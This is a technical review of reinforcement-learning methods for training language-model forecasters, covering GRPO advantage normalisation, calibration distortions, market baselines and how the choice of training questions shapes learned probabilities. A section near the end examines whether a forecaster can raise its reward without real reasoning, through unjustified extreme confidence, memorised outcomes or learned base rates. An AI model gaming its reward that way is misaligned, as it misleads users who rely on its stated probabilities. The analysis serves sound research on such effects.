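Subtracting the market's score doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, because GRPO only compares rollouts on the same question. It can change them in algorithms that compare a rollout with the average of a whole batch of questions. Suppose a batch contains two questions that both resolve Yes. The model forecasts 0.8 on the first, where the market price is 0.95, and 0.6 on the second, where the market price is 0.50. The rewards are 0.96 and 0.84, so the algorithm encourages the first forecast and discourages the second. But the first forecast scored 0.04 below the market and the second scored 0.09 above it, so subtracting the market's score from each reward reverses the signs of the two advantages.

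Over enough training, the model would learn the same thing with or without the baseline. Each update multiplies a rollout's reward by the direction that makes that rollout more likely. These directions average to zero over everything the model might have said, because its probabilities add up to one and so can't all rise together. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward therefore doesn't change the average update, though it can make individual updates much less noisy.

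Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.8, and a model is equally likely to forecast 0.6 or 0.8. Its only adjustable parameter is the log odds of choosing 0.8, and the reward is one minus the Brier score. Here is how strongly a single rollout pushes it towards 0.8:

| Subtracted from the reward | Average push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| The model's average reward, 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
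| The score of a market priced at 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| The average of a large group of rollouts | 0.01 | 0.040 |

The number of questions needed to detect the push grows with the square of the standard deviation. Subtracting nothing therefore takes about 85 times as many questions as subtracting the market's score, and subtracting the average reward takes about four times as many. Subtracting the average reward corrects only for how hard the question is, while the market's score also depends on the outcome, so subtracting it removes some of the luck that all forecasts share.

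Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward before the outcome is known. Such a network can do no better than the second row, so a market price could help PPO. GRPO's group average already does what a market price would do, because the other rollouts face the same outcome.

(Each rollout's own reward is part of GRPO's group average, which shrinks the average update slightly. With G rollouts, the factor is 1 − 1/G, or three-quarters for a group of four. Leaving the rollout's own reward out of the average, as an algorithm called RLOO does, removes this factor.)

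The noise in the last row comes entirely from the outcome. The push is +0.03 if the event happens and −0.07 if it doesn't, no matter how many rollouts the model makes on the same question. Training on more questions can average out this noise.

### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO as first published divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change that standard deviation, so the baseline still cancels, but the division itself changes what the model learns.

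Here are three rollouts on an event with a true chance of 0.8:

| Forecast | Advantage if Yes | Advantage if No | On average | Divided, if Yes | Divided, if No | On average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.043 | +0.157 | −0.003 | −1.31 | +1.20 | −0.81 |
| 0.8 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
| 0.9 | +0.037 | −0.163 | −0.003 | +1.11 | −1.25 | +0.64 |

Dividing by the spread moves the best average score from the honest forecast of 0.8 to a forecast of 0.9. The Brier score discourages overconfidence by pairing frequent small gains with rare large losses, and the division makes those gains and losses about the same size.

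*AlphaBet*, where Ye and colleagues train a model to research and forecast Polymarket events, derives the probability that the model is really being pushed towards. Let q_k be the true chance of outcome k given what the model has read. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of the scores its forecasts would get if k happened, and let ε be a small constant that prevents division by zero. The shifted target is:

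target_k = [q_k ÷ (σ_k + ε)] ÷ Σ_j [q_j ÷ (σ_j + ε)]

The more an outcome would spread out the scores of the model's forecasts, the less it counts in training. The training target equals the true probabilities only if every outcome would spread the scores equally.

For a binary question scored with the Brier score, the formula becomes much simpler. Suppose the model's forecasts cluster around p with a small standard deviation s. If the event happens, the score is −(1 − p)², which changes at a rate of 2(1 − p) as p changes, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − p)s. If it doesn't happen, the standard deviation is about 2ps. Putting these into the formula and ignoring ε gives:

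target = [q ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − p) + (1 − q) ÷ p]

= qp ÷ [qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)]

A model that correctly forecasts 0.8 has a target of 0.64 ÷ 0.68 = 0.94. In odds, the target is the true odds multiplied by the current forecast's odds. Both are 4 to 1 here, so the target is 16 to 1. Once the forecast reaches 16 to 1, the target becomes 64 to 1, or 0.985. Training pushes the forecast towards 1 for any event with a true chance above 50%, and towards 0 for any event below 50%. For a coin flip, the target equals the current forecast, so training does not correct a model that gives heads an 80% chance.

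This derivation assumes large groups and forecasts that stay close together, and it fails near 0 and 1, where the forecasts have no room to spread. It also assumes that every rollout uses the same evidence, though in practice each may find different articles. Ye and colleagues point out that the target moves as the model changes, so the formula gives the direction of the next update but doesn't guarantee where training will end. With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes.

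Dividing by the spread also changes how much each question counts. In tasks with right and wrong answers, the division multiplies advantages by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of being right, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026). The factor is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 10 for one it gets right 99% of the time. In forecasting, a group of forecasts ranging from 0.79 to 0.81 counts about as much as one ranging from 0.2 to 0.8.

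### Testing the effect of division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first tested this on artificial data. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a Yes. They then used the log score as the reward to train a minimal model whose only task was to choose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. With the division, the model ended up at 0.99 for every category above 50% and at 0.01 for every category below it, as the odds calculation suggests, although that calculation used the Brier score.

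They then trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on real biology experiments, asking it how likely it was that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap in this table is the average difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

| Algorithm | Gap, artificial data | Gap, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
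| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here measures only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on real forecasting questions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. These are the summed Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo's test events, where a uniform forecast gets 0.771:

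| Reward | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 (skill 0.01) | 0.673 (skill 0.13) |
| Log score | 0.779 (skill −0.01) | 0.687 (skill 0.11) |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made it worse. Unusable answers explain part of the gap in the first row. The model trained with the division gave 121 of them out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the other model, and each got the worst possible score of 2. Without them, the gap would shrink from 0.090 to about 0.04. The log-score runs are better evidence of the division's effect, because both models gave about ten unusable answers and the gap was still 0.092.

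The difference came mainly from calibration error. The models trained with the division were more confident, but their accuracy in picking the likeliest outcome did not differ significantly. Four training runs of one model aren't many, but their results agree with the theory and the gene experiments.

### AlphaBet's main results

For their main runs, Ye and colleagues left out the division and used the negative Brier score as the reward, with penalties for badly formatted output and no market baseline. They trained on 1,028 Polymarket events, most of which had more than two possible outcomes. The model forecast each event on several dates, with 16 rollouts per date, and GRPO compared only rollouts from the same date. If a group mixed dates, GRPO would favor later forecasts because they are easier, and subtracting each date's market score would no longer cancel out.

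| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.13 |
| Trained on several dates, keeping notes between them | 0.630 | 0.18 |
| Trained on several dates, without notes | 0.626 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, not trained for this | 0.624 | 0.19 |

On a second benchmark, FutureX, the best trained version's score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. A uniform forecast scores 0.680 there, so the model's skill relative to that forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.22.

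To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers saved the articles the trained and untrained models had found and gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. The trained model's articles improved Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model's forecasts were about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the step that the division distorts.

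The trained model's log score was still 0.40 lower than the market's on average, so it typically gave the actual outcome about a third less probability than the market did. By the same measure, the untrained model was no better than a uniform forecast.

### Turtel and colleagues' experiment

Turtel and colleagues ran the first large test of these choices on forecasting questions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions, showing it news headlines from before each forecast date. They compared four methods: GRPO with the division; GRPO without it; ReMax, which in their version subtracts a learned prediction of the reward; and Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In further runs they added 100,000 questions generated by a language model. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, because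 repeating questions led to severe overfitting.

Without other safeguards, GRPO with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. One response gave a probability of 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with Emmanuel Macron. Removing the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%. The two versions differed only in the division, so the comparison is fair, although extreme forecasts aren't always wrong. The version without the division sometimes switched to Chinese mid-sentence or trailed off into fragments, and the researchers added penalties for this in the larger runs.

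ReMax was the most accurate method after training on the 10,000 questions, with a Brier score of 0.199, but it also had twice GRPO's learning rate. The final results below are for 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Both trained models used all 110,000 training questions, and the gap again measures how far stated probabilities were from observed frequencies:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
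| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

ReMax's score benefited from combining seven forecasts, so its 0.002 lead over GRPO is no reason to prefer it. Both trained models scored about 0.04 worse than the market.

The researchers also simulated buying one share on every test question, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, and added a cent to each price for costs. The profit was $52 on $433 of purchases for ReMax, $54 on $428 for GRPO without the division, and $39 for o1. All three were profitable despite having a negative edge over the market. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents.

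If the questions were independent, each total profit would have a standard error of about $14. The profits are therefore probably not due to luck alone, but the trained models' lead over o1 may be. A real trader would probably have earned less. The test excluded only markets with no trading at all, so some prices may have been out of date, and even the untrained model made a profit.

*Future-as-Label* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports that training improved the Brier score of the larger Qwen3-32B by 27%, which is a skill of 0.27 with the untrained model as the baseline. The same calculation gives 0.12 for the ReMax model above, but the two models were tested on different questions.

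### Replacing the outcome with a win rate

None of these methods removes the noise from having only one outcome per question. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) tried to remove it for American football in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*. Their model forecasts, at any point in a game, the chance that the team with the ball will win, and they compare its forecasts with the betting market.

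Singh and colleagues first rewarded the model with the Brier score against the actual result, which made its calibration worse. They argue that a single result is such a noisy target that it pulls the model towards whichever team happened to win. All the plays in a game also share one result, so training on more of them adds few independent outcomes. Rewarding the final number also made the reasoning before it incoherent.

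Their replacement reward compares the forecast with how often teams in similar situations won in past games. The reward is highest when the forecast equals that win rate, whoever wins the current game. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, replacing the outcome with the true chance of 0.8 would make the push exactly +0.01 every time.

The win rate is a base-rate forecast for a narrow reference class. It replaces the outcome instead of being subtracted from the score, so it doesn't cancel, and the model also learns the win rate's errors. A win rate from 100 independent past games has a standard error of up to 0.05, and it doesn't reflect anything missing from the description of the situation, such as an injury to the quarterback.

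To protect the reasoning, the researchers either had the model answer directly or excluded the reasoning from the training updates. The 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much stronger general-purpose model with no special training. But its Brier score only matched those of the general-purpose model and a simple table of win rates. The market scored slightly better than all three, which the researchers attribute to live information from the game.

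The table alone would have been enough for football, but most forecasting questions have too few close precedents for such a table. Turtel et al. and Ye et al. improved their models using single outcomes, so the noise doesn't always prevent a model from improving. Their training questions covered many separate events, which helps average out the luck.

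## How does the mix of training questions shape what a forecaster learns?

Training on many separate events averages out luck, but what the model learns still depends on which events the developer chose. Suppose 200 training questions come with articles reporting that a vote is scheduled and that both main parties support the bill. If 180 of them resolve Yes, a model that forecasts f on all 200 has an average Brier score of (f − 0.9)² + 0.09. This is lowest at f = 0.9, so a proper reward pushes the model towards that forecast. In general, the model learns how often questions with similar wording and evidence resolved Yes in the training set.

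On many questions the articles contain nothing useful, so the model can't tell which ones will resolve Yes. Its best forecast is then the share of these questions that resolve Yes. If that share is 40%, the model learns to forecast 0.4 whenever the articles don't help. This is correct on average for the training set, but the questions that users ask later may resolve Yes much less often.

### When the share of Yes changes

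If 10% of users' questions resolve Yes, a model that always forecasts 0.4 gets an average Brier score of 0.18, the same score as the outdated base rate in the earlier skill-score example. A model that always forecasts 0.1 would get 0.09.

A developer who knows both base rates can correct the forecasts without retraining. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of Yes after seeing some evidence are the base-rate odds multiplied by how many times more common that evidence is before a Yes than before a No. If only the base rate has changed, every forecast's odds should change by the same factor:

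(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 1/6

| Model's forecast | Odds | Odds × 1/6 | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

The correction assumes that evidence relates to outcomes as it did in training, which is often false. Suppose half of the training questions were about announced plans, and 10% of these resolved Yes, while the other half were about sports favourites, and 70% of these resolved Yes. The overall share was 40%. If users ask only about announced plans, the share falls to 10%, but a model that recognises the category already forecasts 0.1. The correction would lower this accurate forecast to 0.018.

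So a developer needs to know why the share changed. The simplest way to find out is to compare forecasts with outcomes within each category, on a few hundred questions like those users ask. Xu and colleagues list calibration under this kind of shift among the problems future research needs to solve.

### Balancing Yes and No

Some developers may want equal numbers of Yes and No answers, so that a model can't do well by leaning towards No. They can do this by discarding some of the questions answered No. In a set of 1,000 questions with 100 Yes answers, they would keep only one in nine of the questions answered No.

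Balancing changes the probabilities that the model learns. Among 100 questions that each have a 20% chance, about 20 resolve Yes and 80 resolve No. Balancing keeps the 20 Yes questions and about nine of the No questions, so 69% of those left resolve Yes. A model trained on the balanced set would learn to forecast 0.69 for events with a 20% chance. Counting each Yes question nine times has the same effect. The developer can undo this by dividing the odds of every forecast by nine. The correction's assumption holds here because the balancing depended only on the outcome.

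Rewording a random half of the questions to ask the opposite also makes about 50% of the answers Yes, but without changing the events or their probabilities. To beat a constant forecast of 0.5, a model then has to recognize which answer means that nothing changes and learn how often that answer is correct. That frequency is still a base rate, but it describes the world rather than how people phrase questions.

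### Which questions carry a training signal?

GRPO compares rollouts on the same question, so a question can teach the model something only if its rollouts differ. When two rollouts forecast f₁ and f₂, with an average of f̄, the advantage of the first is exactly 2(f₁ − f̄)(y − f̄), without the division by the group's spread. Here is the advantage of the higher forecast on three questions:

| Question | True chance | Forecasts | If Yes | If No | On average |
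|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly settled | 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.03 | +0.0196 | −0.0004 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Evidence the model underuses | 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.70 | +0.08 | −0.12 | +0.04 |

The nearly settled question usually produces almost no push, because the rollouts agree. The coin flip produces a large push in a random direction. The push points the right way on average only on the third question, because the model's forecasts there are too low for the evidence it has.

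The gap between the model's forecasts and the truth therefore matters more than the difficulty of the question. A nearly settled question can be very useful if the model's forecasts don't yet reflect how certain the answer is. If an event has a 1% chance and two rollouts forecast 0.1 and 0.3, the higher forecast has an advantage of −0.04 in 99 cases out of 100. Removing all nearly settled questions would take away this training in when to be confident. Bosse and colleagues planned to remove questions to which a simple forecaster gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few.

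In their guest post for Thinking Machines, Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and their colleagues at Mantic note that two rollouts almost never get exactly the same Brier score, which is why they could train with only eight rollouts per question. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, all the rollouts for a question often get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. Even without ties, a nearly settled question is uninformative if the rollouts' forecasts differ by only a percentage point or two.

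Filters can also change what the model learns from the questions that remain. For example, 100 obscure questions might look alike to the model, while the market accurately prices 80 of them at 0.03 and 20 at 0.40, so about 10% resolve Yes. If the developer keeps only questions priced between 0.10 and 0.90 and hides the price, the model sees only the 20 priced at 0.40 and learns to forecast 0.40 for any question of this type. The outcome-based filter that Ye and colleagues use for Forecast-Dojo could have a worse effect in training, because it keeps near-certain questions only when the unlikely outcome happens.

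A developer can also reduce the noise from uncertain questions by changing the label. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing the outcome with a market price from after the forecast date. In the earlier example, where tomorrow's news moves a 50% chance to 20% or 80%, tomorrow's price and the outcome both average 50%, but the price has a variance of 0.09 instead of 0.25. The method needs a good market, because the model will also learn the later price's errors.

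### Questions written from the news

People write too few forecasting questions to train large models, so developers have language models write them. The most detailed account of this comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. (A later version, for the ICML 2026 conference, is called *Curating the Future*.) They started with 248,321 articles from five news outlets, three-quarters of them from *Forbes* and the *Hindustan Times*. One model drafted three questions from each article, and another checked and edited them:

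| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three drafts per article | 744,963 |
| Valid drafts only | 295,274 |
| Best draft from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers removed | 150,500 |
| Unsuitable answer types, such as numbers, removed | 62,279 |
| Events before 2024 removed | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the selected questions leaked the answer in their text or background, even though the instructions warned against this. The second model fixed about 90% of these leaks by rewriting or rejecting the questions, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest.

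Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for answers leaked in the questions. Removing the leaks was enough to make training helpful, but 10,000 questions that passed every filter worked better than 30,000 that passed only the leak check.

Filters of this kind don't remove the bias that comes from generating questions from reported events. For example, one question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. It was generated from an article about Yulia Svyrydenko's confirmation, so it presupposes that parliament will confirm somebody by that date. From such questions, the model learns to forecast who will be confirmed if anyone is, but gets no practice in judging whether a confirmation will happen. If it gives Svyrydenko a 70% chance assuming somebody is confirmed,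 and there is only a 60% chance that parliament confirms anyone in time, the right forecast for her confirmation is 42%.

Yes-or-no questions written from such articles would have a more obvious bias. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 planned mergers go through on time, and journalists report 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. The articles then describe 270 completed mergers and 140 missed deadlines, so 66% of the resulting questions resolve Yes, when the true rate is 30%. A developer could add questions about invented events, which would resolve No, but the model might learn to recognise the inventions.

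Bosse and colleagues avoided the problem by having agents write the questions before anyone knew the answers. The answer to 29% of their questions was Yes, which is close to Metaculus's long-run rate and is some evidence that the method doesn't favour events that happened. The disadvantage is that the outcomes can take up to three months. A developer who can't wait that long could get much the same result by writing questions from old articles and resolving them with later ones, as long as the model writing the questions has no information about what happened.

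An article may also appear weeks after the event it describes, in which case the model may find the answer in earlier articles it is allowed to read. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find when each event happened, then checked the questions by hand. Only 302 of the 1,000 drafts passed all the checks. They skipped the date search for the training set because of its cost, so some training questions may reward finding an old report instead of forecasting.

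### Free-form answers and three rewards

Chandak and colleagues chose questions with free-form answers, mostly names and places, partly because a model can easily get a yes-or-no question right despite bad reasoning. They also wanted to avoid the narrow focus of each platform, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sports on Kalshi.

The model gives one answer and a probability p that it is right. The Brier reward for this format, where higher is better, is 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is 2cp − p². This is highest at p = c, where it equals c². Answering "Unknown" with p = 0 gives a reward of zero.

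They compared this reward with a plain reward of 1 for a right answer, and with the sum of the two. These are the highest expected rewards for naming an answer:

| Chance the answer is right | Brier reward | Brier reward plus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

On a hard question, the Brier reward alone gives a model almost no reason to name a candidate, and the model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. When the reward also included a bonus for a correct answer, this fell to about 4%, accuracy was higher, and the Brier score was as good. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by reporting its probability honestly. The model trained on the bonus alone had no incentive to state accurate probabilities, and it became so overconfident that it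 scored worse than it would have by always answering "Unknown".

They also trained the same model on three sets of 20,000 questions and tested it on free-form questions from *The Guardian*. Before training, its Brier reward was −0.009:

| Training questions | Brier reward after training |
|---|---|
| Free-form | 0.086 |
| Half free-form, half yes-or-no | 0.065 |
| Yes-or-no | 0.004 |

Training only on free-form questions didn't improve results on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, while the other two training sets did. The final model therefore trained on all 52,183 free-form questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The researchers kept the two formats in separate batches, which they found crucial for good results on yes-or-no questions. Shuffling the formats together would have left fewer than ten yes-or-no questions in each batch of 256.

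We can learn little about base rates from this comparison, because the two sets of questions differed in more than format. The free-form questions came from *Forbes* articles, while the yes-or-no questions came from Manifold and covered five years, so the model's pretraining data probably included many of their outcomes.

None of these training studies varied only the share of Yes answers, or only the difficulty of the questions. A developer could fairly easily vary the share of Yes answers by wording questions about the same set of events so that 10%, 50% or 90% resolve Yes. They could then train a copy of the model on each version and test all three copies on the same later questions. To test the effect of difficulty, the developer could select equally large sets of questions by their market price on the forecast date. Without such experiments, the claims above about the effects of the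 question mix rest mainly on the mathematics of proper scores.

### Many questions about one period

Training questions have to be recent, or their answers will already be in the model's pretraining data. Lee and colleagues point out that this limits the training set to one period of history. A model trained on questions about hundreds of economic indicators during a boom may learn that indicators usually rise, and forecast badly in the next recession.

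Correlated questions also contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If the outcomes of n questions have an average correlation of ρ, the average outcome is as noisy as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.02, 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 48 independent ones, and 2,000 questions to about 49. Adding questions about other periods or unrelated subjects helps much more than adding similar ones.

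Checking for duplicates doesn't catch different questions that depend on the same event. Of the 1,499 questions in the set built by Bosse and colleagues, 121 are about diplomacy in the Gaza war and 61 are about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. A language model compared random pairs of questions within each topic, found no duplicates, and rated 70% of the pairs completely different. But two questions about different meetings can still depend on the same ceasefire.

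Repeated forecasts of one event are an extreme case, because they all share one outcome. To stop long events from dominating, Ye and colleagues gave each event roughly as many forecast dates as the square root of its number of available days, but at least three and at most ten. An event with 36 available days gets six dates, and one with 100 gets ten.

Lee and colleagues propose two ways to use older events. The first is to ask about comparisons that models are unlikely to remember, such as which of two products released at the same time sold better. They cite a project that trained a model on 7,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would do better on benchmarks. The model was right on 77% of 1,500 later pairs, while untrained agents did no better than chance. Comparisons also have a convenient base rate of 50% when the two options are listed in random order.

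They also propose having a language model invent news reports leading to the opposite of what happened, so that the forecaster has to rely on the articles instead of its memory. To avoid distorting the probabilities, they would choose between the real and the invented outcome according to how likely each seemed at the time. They haven't tested this, and its success would depend on how realistic the invented articles were.

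### How much evidence the model gets

In Levy's thesis, training went badly when the signal was weak. After the two noisy arithmetic runs described earlier, Levy repeated the experiment with more random draws. Models trained on random outcomes got about 65% of the original answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The model trained on the right answers got 75%, and the one rewarded only for formatting got 67.5%, so training on random outcomes seemed worse than giving no useful feedback.

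In a note added in October 2026, Levy says these runs used GRPO's division by the group's spread, and that this weakens the results. The division could explain much of the damage. If the right answer to a problem is 60, the division pushes the model towards a higher number, which then counts as wrong.

Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real questions from Manifold and Metaculus, and gave them old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up forecasting 50% on every question. Levy attributes this to outcomes being too noisy for training on this scale. Base-rate learning doesn't explain it, because a model that had learned the base rate would have done better unless exactly half of the questions resolved Yes. The division isn't an obvious explanation either, since it usually makes forecasts more extreme.

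Lee and colleagues argue that how much noise a developer can tolerate depends on how many similar questions there are. If a market misprices a type of event by five percentage points and the true chance is 50%, the developer needs about 100 outcomes before their average is typically as close to the true chance as the price is. With fewer similar cases, the price is the better label.

Levy's more successful models learned from the prices of 512 Polymarket questions, with a short news summary for each. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all stopped improving at about the same level, which suggests that the summaries were limiting them. The models also relied too heavily on the summaries. For a question on whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by 11 July 2025, the summary wrongly stated that the question had already resolved Yes. A trained model answered 100%,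 while the market price was 0.6%. Ignoring the summary and forecasting a base rate would have done far better.

Mantic's results also suggest that a model learns more when it has good evidence. Its training questions came with research that other agents had gathered, and the model had tools for describing an event's possible timing as a mixture of scenarios. On Metaculus's baseline score, where higher is better, training improved the model from 38.6 to 45.8. Without the research and the tools, training added only about 3 points, and the model never reached the 38.6 it had scored with them before training. Since Mantic removed both together, the difference may not come from the research alone.

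A forecaster that always answered 18.8%, the share of questions that resolved Yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, nearly half of the trained model's score. Training raised the model's lead over this constant forecast from 16.3 points to 23.5.

This gain may be overstated because the training period overlapped with the test period. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions came from a tournament held between April and June 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but it had trained on outcomes from the same months and later, so it could have learned how that period turned out, which no forecaster could have known at the time. Testing only on questions from after the training period would rule this out.

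### Can a model earn the reward without reasoning?

Lee and colleagues argue that the reward in forecasting is too simple. In mathematics, a model is unlikely to reach the right answer without sound steps. But a forecaster can earn a higher reward just by moving its forecasts towards 0% or 100%, whether or not its research justifies that, and may then have no incentive to improve its research or reasoning.

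On new questions, unjustified confidence worsens a model's expected score under a proper scoring rule. There is a stronger case that training encourages overconfidence when questions are repeated, because the model can memorise their outcomes and then be certain. Turtel and colleagues found severe overfitting when they repeated questions. Chandak and colleagues went through their training set five times but still got better forecasts on later events, perhaps because answers that are names are harder to memorise than a Yes or a No.

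Lee and colleagues also cite the extreme forecasts in Turtel's experiments. Most of these forecasts disappeared when the researchers stopped dividing by the group's spread, so the training algorithm caused more of them than the reward did.

A weaker version of the argument seems right to me: a large improvement in reward can come from very little reasoning. Consider a model that starts by always saying 0.5 and ends up as a good forecaster:

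| Share of Yes | Always 0.5 | Always the base rate | Good forecaster | Part of the gain from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 84% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 14% |

On the lopsided set, most of the improvement comes from learning a single number, the base rate. The model can still learn more, because once all its rollouts reflect the base rate, they differ mainly in how they use the evidence, and GRPO rewards the better ones. But a fall in the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09 is not yet evidence that the model can judge individual events.

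Two examples from Chandak and colleagues show both kinds of learning. In the first, the question was which country would face a new 25% American tariff, and the correct answer was India. The model first answered South Korea with 85% confidence, then lowered its confidence to 60%, and finally answered China with 30%. Its reward rose from −0.72 to −0.09 although it never found the right answer. In the second, the question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange programme. The model first answered Kristi Noem, the head of homeland security, with 95% confidence. After more training, it used the mention of the Secretary of State in the question's background and correctly answered Marco Rubio.

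Two examples can't show how common each kind is, but free-form training did raise average accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% in the comparison of training sets. Lowering the stated probabilities can't explain that gain, because accuracy doesn't depend on them. Some of the gain could still come from learning which names appear often in the news.

To encourage better reasoning, Lee and colleagues suggest having another model grade it, or asking related questions, such as whether a candidate will lead the polls in October as well as whether she will win. But grading reasoning is difficult because, as Xu and colleagues warn, an agent's written reasoning can be coherent without supporting its conclusion. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* tested a model whose reward depended partly on a grade for its reasoning, and found that it did better than a simpler system on numerical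 questions but worse on yes-or-no questions. The two systems also differed in design and answered few questions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of grading.

### Separating base rates from use of evidence

Several tests can show whether a trained model has learned more than base rates:

| Test | If it knows only category base rates | If it uses evidence well |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the articles | Forecasts stay the same | Scores get worse |
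| Swap in articles that point the other way | Forecasts stay the same | Forecasts move with the articles |
| Compare with each category's base rate | No edge | Positive edge |

Ye and colleagues ran the first test on 12 models. Without research tools, the models' average Brier score stayed near 0.769 throughout an event's life, almost the same as the 0.771 for a uniform forecast. All 12 did better with the tools. Between one forecast date and the next, their scores improved by 0.071 on average when a lot of new evidence had appeared, but by only 0.007 when very little had. Models that only stated base rates wouldn't show this pattern.

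Removing the articles can be an unfair test of a model that was always trained with them, since it may respond badly to an unfamiliar prompt. Chandak and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their model a random number of article excerpts during training, from none to five.

Swapping the articles tests whether a model's forecast follows the evidence, but a model can also follow evidence too readily. The false summary about the ceasefire was an accidental version of this test, and Levy's model failed by treating it as true. The test should include both credible and unreliable articles, because a good forecaster should change its forecast when the articles are credible and stay closer to the base rate when they aren't.

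The negation test described earlier checks whether a model tends to lean towards Yes or No. Training doesn't necessarily fix this. Chandak and colleagues tested their model with ten checks of logical consistency, and its average violation fell from 0.031 to 0.026 after training, but its violation on the check that compares a question with its opposite rose from 0.043 to 0.063. A model that predicts only from how often things change can pass this check, so passing it isn't evidence of research skill.

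Other methods are meant to show why a forecaster improved. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues combined 1,417 past questions with a fixed collection of 15 million documents. Because every agent searches the same documents, the researchers can distinguish an agent's skill at research from its skill at judging what it finds. The forecasting company Lightning Rod divides its models' gains into less bias, more information and less noise. It found that Brier and log rewards led to similar overall gains, but with different proportions coming from each of the three.

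A simpler check uses only the untrained model's forecasts. The developer adds one constant to the log odds of every forecast, choosing the constant that gives the best Brier score on the training questions, then scores the shifted forecasts on the test questions. In the public Thinking Machines recipe, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.200 to 0.171. If the shift alone had brought it to 0.185, about half of the improvement would have been possible without learning anything about individual events. Fitting a separate constant for each category would also show how much of the rest came from category base rates.
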